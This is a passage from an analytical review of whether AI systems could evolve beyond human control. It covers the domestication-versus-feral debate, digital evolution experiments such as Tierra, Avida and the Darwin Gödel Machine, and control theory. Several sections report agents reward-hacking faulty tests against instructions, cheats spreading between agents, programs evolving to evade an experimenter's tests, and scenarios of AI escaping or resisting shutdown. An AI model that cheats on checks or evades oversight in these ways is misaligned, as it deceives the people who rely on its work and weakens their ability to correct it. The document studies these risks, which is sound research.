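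Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces rates populations along several dimensions instead of asking whether natural selection is present or absent. The dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck, and whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness. Some populations only marginally meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. For example, empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

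Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the paradigm cases of natural selection. Developers borrow features from unrelated models, so lines of descent mix, and new versions often differ from old ones by large, planned changes. People also influence which variants arise and choose which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider that choice the most important factor, because a breeder who always picks the tame animals will end up with tame animals even if the mutations are random.

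The point about tangled descent seems less reassuring than the others. Bacteria also pass genes between unrelated lineages, and as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out, this lets them acquire antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutation. The argument that AI will turn out differently therefore depends mostly on who does the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control of reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems were clearly domesticated when the paper appeared, because people decided which models to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression.

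One objection is that an AI system might work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce the selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more deceptive without developers noticing and correcting it. This is a fair reply to the worry about deliberate scheming, but Hendrycks describes a simpler mechanism that doesn't assume selfishness. Training rewards answers that people believe to be correct, so a model can do well by telling people what they want to hear, even if it has no hidden motive. Flattery is a long way from a drive for power, but it shows that breeders can select for misleading behaviour without meaning to.

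Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would have "gone feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They think many generations of such competition would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. They do not rule out that someone might start such a contest on purpose, or that a system might escape by accident. Escape has many precedents in biology. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domesticated species have returned to the wild even though domestication can leave them poorly suited to life there.

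By this definition a fully autonomous AI could not be domesticated, since no humans would control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that its evolution still need not be blind. A highly intelligent system could plan its own development, and they ask why it would rely on clumsy trial and error instead. Lo and Zhao trace this idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected control over the evolution of artificial organisms to pass from people to the organisms themselves.

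This part of their case bears most directly on Landry's argument because it makes the system the breeder of its own parts. On Landry's reasoning, selection would still act on whatever effects this breeder missed. Boudry and Friederich give no reason to think that a superintelligent breeder would detect nearly everything. But human breeders detected very little and still produced gentle dogs, so missing some effects does not by itself make a breeder fail.

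### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI and robotics researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They study AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires replication, heredity, variation and selection. They also describe a threshold of complexity beyond which evolution can keep producing more complexity, and suggest that it may matter more than whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. An announcement from Szathmáry's institute, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

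Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as in the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, partly because experiments with very simple digital organisms have produced them.

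They think some current techniques are moving AI toward becoming feral, though they do not claim this has already happened. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Since the agents are programs, those that get better at programming also get better at improving agents.

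Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then in a shorter letter to the journal, *Domesticated, not feral*. The essay points out that humans chose the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents can reproduce only by fixing bugs and solving coding problems that people set, so the system is still a breeding programme. That seems correct, because the designers still decide what counts as success even though the machine produces the variants automatically.

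It is less clear whether breeders can keep control of something they breed for intelligence. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helped the cow or the maize to escape. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select it for cognitive ability, and humans control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which developers have improved for decades. They now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that can run software and spend money could use extra ability in many more ways. The example shows that ability alone does not make a system try to escape, but an agent that had some other reason to evade control might still use extra ability to do so.

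Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can download a model whose parameters are public, modify it and pass it on. A company might train a model to be docile, but a platform might then favour versions that hold users' attention, and a criminal might favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Thousands of people with different preferences bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme, and they produced many different breeds. Boudry accepts that breeders with bad intentions could do harm, as tobacco companies did with addictive cigarettes, but attributes that harm to the people doing the selecting.

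*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even careful breeding could go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. Developers cannot select against a failure they have not seen, and this one would occur about ten times a day in a system with ten million daily uses.

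Boudry replied in a further essay that dog breeders knew nothing about genes and that they too had to select by behaviour. But a bad-tempered dog usually hurts one person, and the breeder can respond before the next litter, whereas a fault in widely copied software could appear everywhere on the same day.

The authors also saw reason to expect feral AI soon, because some AI systems have already copied themselves to other machines in experiments and agents able to deceive people could gain more ways to replicate. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that the principle ignores the benefits people lose by waiting. For instance, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease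 itself caused far more. But Boudry allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify an exception.

The two sides are closer on policy than the exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues want controls on replication, records that treat model variants as genetic material, and selection pressures that penalise deception and loss of control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some could plausibly escape eventually.

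They disagree more about what would happen next. Müller and colleagues fear that AI could dominate or replace humans, partly because imperfect attempts to control it would select for systems that resist control. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems hunting feral ones. A reader of Boudry's first essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might likewise keep some of its trained habits, but how long they lasted would depend on how quickly it evolved.

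Boudry also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. The comparison fits AI programs that run on servers people build and power, since a program that destroyed those people would destroy itself, but not a fully autonomous AI, which by definition would not need people. Boudry's reassurance may therefore apply to the first feral systems but not to the kind that concerns Landry.

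A second letter asked how a regulator could recognise an evolvable system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think it will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They would assess five properties of a deployed system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances
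- whether it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, markets or anything else select among the variants
- how much access it has to browsers, cloud computers, robots and the like

Rana and Singh's test is "Can this system become a lineage?" They cite Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. Under their proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent for everything that can change, and could not release agents that acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also have to run agents in isolated environments, make each variant revocable, log risky actions independently and test that shutdown works.

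These proposals make the debate more concrete, but they include no numerical scale for how close a system is to evolving. The five properties also don't distinguish the breeder scenario from the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh count benchmarks and market performance as selection pressures, so a fleet of agents could have all five properties while people still decided which agents to keep. To tell the scenarios apart, a regulator would also need to know whether a variant could spread after its owners decided to stop it.

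### Goals and deception without a stake in survival

Some of the disagreement concerns what words like "goal" and "deception" mean. Boudry uses them in their biological sense, in which deception means sending false information to help oneself survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings does not know that it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those patterns spread if birds fall for them. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools a particular user. On this view, the model only appears to deceive, just as a model that declares its love for a user only appears to be in love.

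Boudry similarly argues that evolved animals have persistent drives tied to self-preservation, while the goals that programmers set are narrow and depend on context. He cites Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Drexler adds that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then disappear, with no lasting entity to preserve.

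Drexler's description is useful, but it does not quite support Boudry's conclusion. In Boudry's example, the stake belongs to the moth's genes, which outlast the moth. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the blogger bturtel applies the same reasoning to AI, treating the traits and parameter patterns that developers carry over as the replicators. The model is only their vehicle and need not reproduce without help, just as a parasite need not build its own host. On this view, a pattern that makes users trust a model more than they should has a stake, because developers are more likely to keep it in the next release. This feedback is real but probably weak so far, because major releases are few, developers change a lot between them, and they often select against deception when they find it.

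The distinction helps predict what will reduce apparent deception. Better training data and instructions might remove most of it if it comes from imitating human stories, but if it has spread because it fooled the people doing the selecting, more selection by the same people could make it worse. A supervisor has a problem in both cases, because if an agent falsely reports that it has tested a valve, the valve may fail whether or not the agent had anything to gain.

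Landry's argument does not depend on who is right on this point, since the parts that selection favours could be things without desires, such as pumps. Boudry similarly allows that a virus may do great harm without wanting to kill anyone.

### When competition sets the breeder's criteria

A person can control which AI systems multiply and still have little freedom to decide what to select for. Boudry and Friederich respond to this possibility with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers' concern for their own safety. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They report a similar improvement in nuclear power. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because its uses are varied and its workings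 opaque, but do not think either difference would favour selfish systems.

Aviation shows that competition can reward safety when the customers are the people at risk. With AI agents, much of the risk may fall on others. Suppose a shipping company is choosing between two agents to book its freight. One explains its decisions, waits for approval on large orders and costs $100,000 a year, including staff time. The other works alone and costs $70,000 a year, but adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious error. Such an error would cost the company $2 million and everyone else $8 million.

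For the company, the expected cost of the cheaper agent is

$70,000 + 1% × $2,000,000 = $90,000,

so it buys that one. If the company had to count everyone's losses, the figure would be $170,000, and it would choose the agent that is easier to supervise. In fact, any rule that made the company pay more than $3 million of the damage would be enough to change its decision.

The manager in this example is a breeder who selects for low cost. This also favors agents that are hard to supervise, although nobody wants that. If the developer bases its next model on sales, that model will probably be even harder to supervise.

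How quickly the cheaper agent spreads depends on whether firms copy their rivals. Suppose it begins with a tenth of the market. If its users merely grow faster than their rivals, so that the log-odds of its share rise by 0.05 a year, it will reach half the market in about 44 years and nine-tenths in about 88. If rivals also adopt the agent and the log-odds rise by 0.3 a year, it will reach those shares in about 7 and 15 years. The faster case seems more likely, because copying a competitor is usually much easier than driving it out of business.

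The manager can choose the company's agent but cannot bring the market into the state the company prefers, so the manager does not control the market by Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires the ability to set and reset goals, even control within the company is doubtful. If putting supervision first would bankrupt the company, the manager has little freedom to do so. A dog breeder, by contrast, can decide to breed calmer dogs next year and stay in business.

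This also weakens Boudry's point that many breeders will produce many kinds of AI, because competing firms may all want the same thing. *The sterile society* describes a general tendency of this kind, "hyperselection", in which people pick a measurable proxy for what they value and compete on it until the alternatives disappear. Cost per completed task would be an obvious proxy for an agent's quality.

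Even so, this differs greatly from the ecosystem scenario, because the agents spread through people's decisions, and a government can influence all of those decisions by changing the incentives. A liability rule would quickly change the shipping company's choice, but it would not affect a program that was copying itself onto stolen servers. Hendrycks would add that governments also compete, and one that imposes costly rules may worry about falling behind another. An international agreement could relieve that pressure, though it is much harder to get than a national law.

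Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this kind of influence as well. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, firms would have less reason to please human customers and workers, and governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or escaping. The argument concerns incentives over decades and is hard to test in advance. The aviation example does not answer it, because aviation became safer while passengers and voters still had the power to demand safety.

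Competition could lead to fully autonomous AI without any system going feral. Firms could gradually automate all the remaining work that keeps the machines running, with a human manager approving each purchase because it cost less than the alternative.

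## What has been observed of selection and spread in digital systems

Nobody has built a fully autonomous AI, so the evidence on how selection would act on one comes from simpler cases: programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, evolutionary searches that developers run, teams of AI agents that read one another's work, and computer viruses. Each case is relevant to only some of the nine steps in Landry's argument.

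### Parasites in a simulated computer

The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processing time. Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into a memory that could hold 60,000. The program measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of that size, copied itself there and began again. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, Tierra started deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also introduced mutations, changing roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no target for the programs, and those that left more copies became more common.

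Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single changed bit could produce one. The original program used short patterns of instructions to mark where its parts began and ended. In Ray's example, a mutation turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra prevented programs only from overwriting one another's code, not from running it, so they could copy themselves with a neighbour's routine. Ray noted in *parasites* (1996) that they did this almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much code to copy.

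Some hosts of 79 instructions were then resistant, but a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could use them anyway. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later, took over the processing time of any parasite that ran their code, and drove the parasites extinct. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

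Tierra is good evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the argument (growth-oriented parts appear, and selection favours them). Nobody designed the parasites, and they spread because they copied quickly. Tierra is much weaker evidence for step 5, since nothing in it was trying to preserve the original program. Ray had also designed Tierra's instructions so that mutated programs would often still work. Even so, later researchers found no lasting growth in the complexity of its programs, and runs eventually stopped producing anything new.

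### When the experimenter tries to stop selection

Avida, a later system of the same kind, provided something closer to a test of step 5. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Programs in Avida earn extra processing time by performing certain computations. Ofria's system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

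Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the rewarded computations only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

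Selection defeated two controls here, although no program planned to evade them. This supports Landry's view that selection works on whatever a controller fails to measure. The third control held, apparently because it measured the trait Ofria cared about in the environment where it mattered. Step 5 requires every possible control to fail, and this one didn't. But Ofria knew exactly which trait to suppress, could inspect every program and could delete any of them immediately. The managers of a planet-wide industrial system would have none of these advantages in full.

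Another case in the collection is relevant to steps 1 and 2, which concern effects that no system can foresee. Adrian Thompson used evolution to wire a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also got worse when Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, because the evolved design relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between them. This is an example of what Ellen calls implicit learning, since the circuit relied on physical effects that no designer would have put in a model of the chip. It also shows a weakness of such learning, because the circuit depended on quirks of one chip, and copying the wiring to another would not reliably copy the ability.

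Two further results are mixed on whether changes accumulate. In one Avida experiment, about half the populations evolved the ability to check whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, an earlier mutation had halved the program's fitness, so selection can build complex functions even when some of the steps are very harmful. But when researchers allowed the mutation rate to evolve, selection sometimes reduced it to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so programs that stopped mutating did better in the short run, and adaptation then stalled. Landry's argument depends on a continuing supply of variation, which selection does not always maintain.

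Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. The collection shows that selection can produce results the designers did not intend, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. In many cases the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it, often after several attempts.

### Evolutionary search under human direction

Random mutation is no longer the main source of variation when developers use evolution to improve software. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose two main components are a language model that modifies the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*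 (2026).

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and hardware circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses, so evolutionary search is already improving the computing systems that AI runs on. People decide what counts as an improvement, but specifying it can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method is no longer confined to one company, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

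*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the agents that write the code. Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and working methods, and only the code changes. A parent agent examines its own test results to choose what to improve, and the new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents are more likely to become parents if they score highly and have few offspring.

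After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolving agents had become better at making improvements. The evolved code also did better when a newer language model replaced the old one, scoring 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench tasks compared with 19.0 per cent for the original code. Because the improvements were in code that anyone could copy exactly, they could be inherited without loss.

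In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. Scores rose from 0 to 0.71 on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and from 0.06 to 0.37 on designing rewards for simulated robots. The original agent scored 0 on the first task because it didn't give answers in the required format, so that gain looks larger than it was. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents partly by how promising their descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works.

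All this shows that software can usefully modify itself, as step 2 assumes, but it gives no direct support to step 3. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports no harmful behaviour in its agents. However, its experiments used fixed tests and a fixed rule for choosing parents, which favoured high scorers but gave every agent in the archive some chance. The *Hyperagents* experiments also used fixed tests, and the main ones used a fixed method of choosing parents. These are clear cases of the breeder scenario, so they can't show what the same agents would evolve into if people no longer decided which ones to copy. *Hyperagents* also reports preliminary experiments in which the system modifies how it chooses parents, so people may end up fixing less of the process.

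It is also unclear how much of this progress is cumulative. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of four search systems, of 100 rounds each. The best program was typically only six generations from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. About 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. A language model can change much more in one step than a random mutation can, so a short lineage may still contain a lot of progress. But these lineages are far shorter than the hundreds of generations over which Landry expects selection to reshape a system.

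The same study found that selection sometimes favoured the wrong programs. On the contest problems, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30 per cent of the time, improving the score on the visible tests but not on hidden ones. In one case, a program's visible score rose while its contest rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. This is a mild version of step 4. Variants spread because they did well on a test, at the expense of what people wanted from them, even though people had written the test.

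### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams can pass on behaviour without copying any code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating to pass the tests and allowed agents to stop and report the issue instead. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

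The following results are all for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
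| In a large network, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |
| In a large network, no neighbour cheating | 2% |

Each network had 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. The log-odds of cheating rose by about 0.4 a round, compared with 0.03 a generation for the gene in Yudkowsky's example. The spread evidently depended a great deal on the task, since on another problem no agent copied the planted cheater in any round.

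How often agents cheated also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study, cited by Vaid, an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In the networks, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 per cent without them. In a smaller experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the team record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

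Imitation of this kind is a form of heredity, because an agent that reads another's cheating comes to cheat in the same way. The agents vary, since some cheat and others don't. Selection also occurs, because agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The cheat therefore meets all of Lewontin's conditions, although the agents don't reproduce and their learned parameters never change.

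For evolution to be cumulative, small improvements must also survive copying. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Agents passed on only the general idea that cheating worked or was allowed, so any refinement in the first agent's code would probably have been lost. The behaviour must also outlast the agents that carry it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect had disappeared.

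A shared library that nobody cleans could preserve behaviour for longer. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which a swarm of agents honestly solved 37 mathematical problems before one agent found a way to cheat. The swarm then cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* that the platform saved every accepted proof in a library that all the agents used. The library therefore passed on fraudulent proofs as well as sound ones. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

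Training data could also carry a behaviour from one generation of models to the next. If developers trained a new model on the accepted work of older agents, the model could learn a cheat contained in that work, and every copy of the model would inherit it. Several studies that Vaid cites found that cheating learned in training can carry over to unrelated tasks. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would have lasting effects. Developers could remove such examples if they recognised them, but in this case the automated check had already marked them as good work.

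Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents shared ideas for cheating on a task through a message board, and the behaviour seems to have spread among them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have gathered agents that would have cheated anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose what each agent saw.

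These results mainly support step 4 of Landry's argument, since they show that a behaviour can spread through a system against its instructions. The evidence on step 5 is mixed, because rejecting cheats was a weak control, while early warnings and a different model were strong ones. But passing a faulty test doesn't give an agent more copies, hardware or energy. Nobody has yet observed the growth-oriented parts of step 3 taking over a working AI system.

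### Why computer viruses have not evolved out of control

The best-known programs that copy themselves in the open are computer viruses and worms. One of the first, Creeper, moved between machines on an early computer network in 1971, and another program, Reaper, found and deleted it. In a reply to a reader, Boudry calls viruses a decades-long natural experiment. They have had billions of machines to infect since the 1980s, and they have neither taken over the internet nor brought down civilisation.

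This is evidence that people can live with self-copying software. It is less informative about evolution because, as Ray noted in 1991, almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work. Ray thought viruses could replicate but were unlikely ever to evolve. Boudry points out that some viruses are designed to mutate, but these "polymorphic" viruses mostly vary their appearance by a method their programmers wrote in advance. When a virus gains a new ability, a person has usually added it.

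Language models weaken this barrier because they can change a program in ways that often leave it running and sometimes improve it. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this ability. A self-copying program that had it would have the useful variation that viruses lack, so their record is a poor guide to how it would behave. That record is more useful for predicting the defences the program would face, since antivirus companies, network operators and the owners of infected machines would all still have reasons to remove it. One of Boudry's readers adds that every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it for something else, and that an AI system trying to improve itself would need to steal so much computing power that it could hardly stay hidden.

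### How far present systems are from maintaining themselves

AI systems have copied their own software to other machines in experiments, as Müller and colleagues noted. This is much less than the self-maintenance in Ellen's definition, because the copies still depend on people for chips, power and repairs. Ray's 45-instruction parasite was also dependent, since it could reproduce only when a complete program was nearby to do the copying.

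Lehman and colleagues remarked in 2018 that engineers had yet to build robots capable of robust self-reproduction. Automation has advanced a great deal since then, and factories use robots for many steps in making electronics. But automating most steps is not enough for a system to maintain itself. Without human help, it must replace every type of essential part at least as fast as those parts wear out, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. A system that made all its own motors, cables and circuit boards but could not make chips would eventually stop working as its chips failed.

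No present AI system comes close to this standard, so no one has observed steps 6 to 9, in which self-serving parts take over the system and its physical needs displace living things. For now, people could stop any AI system by withholding chips, power or repairs, if they knew where it was running and agreed to act. That safeguard would weaken with each type of part that machines learned to make for themselves, and it would be gone by the time a system met Ellen's definition.

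## Proved limits on prediction and control, and how far they reach

The first two steps of Landry's argument are that no system can fully track its surroundings and that self-modifying machinery has effects no system can foresee. We can examine both steps before a self-maintaining AI exists. Mathematicians have proved several limits of this general kind. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, surveys them as evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and argues that a solution to the control problem would contradict several established results.

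The theorems rule out controlling an AI only if control requires something they prove impossible. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen grants that every method of control is incomplete, and asks whether we would have more control than we need to prevent human extinction. By that standard, a proof that perfect knowledge or prediction is impossible matters only if preventing extinction would require nearly perfect knowledge or prediction.

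### The control loop in a thermostat and a power grid

The five steps of Ellen's control loop are to detect, model, simulate, compare and correct. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees barely needs to model or simulate. It detects the air temperature around its sensor, compares that with the two limits, and corrects by switching the heater on or off. Its model of the room is a single number. It doesn't simulate anything, because its designer worked out in advance that the heater would warm the room faster than the walls lost heat. It doesn't need to forecast the weather or when someone will open a window.

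Even so, the thermostat can't hold the room at exactly 20 degrees. Yampolskiy quotes an argument for this by W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. This kind of regulator gets information about disturbances only through the error it is supposed to remove. If it kept the error at zero, it would have no information to act on and couldn't keep the error there. The room therefore has to cool a little before the heater comes on. This rules out perfect control by a thermostat, but a two-degree range allows more than enough error for it to work.

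A thermostat can also cause a disaster while working exactly as designed. If the heater leaks carbon monoxide, the room can stay at 20 degrees while the people in it die. Better temperature control would not help, because nothing measures the gas. This failure is much closer to Landry's worry than the small temperature error is.

Controlling a power grid uses all five steps. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and the frequency of the current (50 cycles per second in Europe) falls when demand exceeds supply. Meters detect the frequency, the voltages and the flows along the lines. Software combines thousands of readings, some of them faulty, into a model of the network, and simulates what would happen if a line or power station failed. Operators compare the results with the equipment's limits, and correct by changing the output of power stations or, as a last resort, by cutting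 off some customers. Nobody can predict when each household will boil a kettle, but individual choices largely average out, and generators respond automatically to the frequency.

On 14 August 2003, several of these steps failed together in North America. An alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the operators didn't notice. The regional coordinator's software could not produce a reliable model of the network because it lacked current data on a line that had failed. Power lines sagged into trees and shut down, their load shifted to other lines, and about 50 million people lost power. Better information could have prevented the blackout, so it was a failure of a particular control system rather than an example of a proved limit on control.

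Ellen argues that a fully autonomous AI would face a limit at every step of the loop. Sensors cannot record the world in microscopic detail, and a model has to leave things out to fit in memory. A simulation cannot follow every physical interaction at once. Comparison becomes ambiguous because whether something is an error can depend on its context. For example, a filter for the word "kill" should not block a plan to kill a bill in parliament. Finally, the system can physically correct only some of what happens.

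Ellen adds that the gaps compound from step to step. If each of the five steps handled 99 per cent of harmful effects, together they would handle about 95 per cent. But the loop repeats, so if an effect lasted for three rounds and the misses were independent, only about one in 8,500 such effects would escape every time. This improvement depends heavily on independence, since a sensor that cannot register carbon monoxide will miss it in every round.

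Control theory has exact terms for such blind spots, and Yampolskiy's survey includes them. A state is uncontrollable if no control signal can bring it about, and unobservable if the system's outputs do not reveal it. Suppose one pipe feeds two identical water tanks equally, and a single gauge shows the total. The operator can change the total, but can neither see nor correct a difference between the tanks. If a second pipe connects the tanks, the difference will disappear on its own. If the difference grows instead, one tank may overflow while the gauge shows a normal total. Another valve and gauge would solve the problem, so the limit applies to a particular set of sensors and controls, which engineers can often change.

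### How many responses a controller needs

Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, concerns the number of different responses a controller has. Suppose any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, then

number of outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*.

With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, the controller must use at least one response for 100 or more disturbances. Those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least 100 outcomes remain possible however the controller chooses its responses.

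The controller needs fewer responses if people accept more outcomes. If it needs 1,000 responses when only one outcome is acceptable, it may need only 10 when 100 are acceptable and two when 500 are. One response can also handle several disturbances. A thermostat can cope with many kinds of weather by switching a heater on and off, because a cold wind and an open window both require heat.

Ellen points out that a controller's signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals in the environment. By Ashby's law, this is a problem only if those other signals need different responses. The direction in which each air molecule moves doesn't affect anyone's survival, but temperature, oxygen and food supply do, and a controller would need enough responses to keep them within fairly narrow limits. It would therefore have to counter far fewer disturbances than there are physical events, but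 nobody has estimated how many for a planet-wide industrial system.

A controller with enough responses must still choose the right one. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome occurs nearly every time. They proved that, among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest always makes the same response to the same state of the system.

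This is a very weak sense of "model". A sprinkler that turns on when the lawn is dry and off when it is damp could qualify, although it contains nothing about roots or rain. A regulator that always does the same thing also qualifies when that works best. Low entropy means only that outcomes are consistent, and they can be consistently bad, as when a sprinkler reliably kills the grass. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's actual state, whereas a real controller often has to infer that state from incomplete data.

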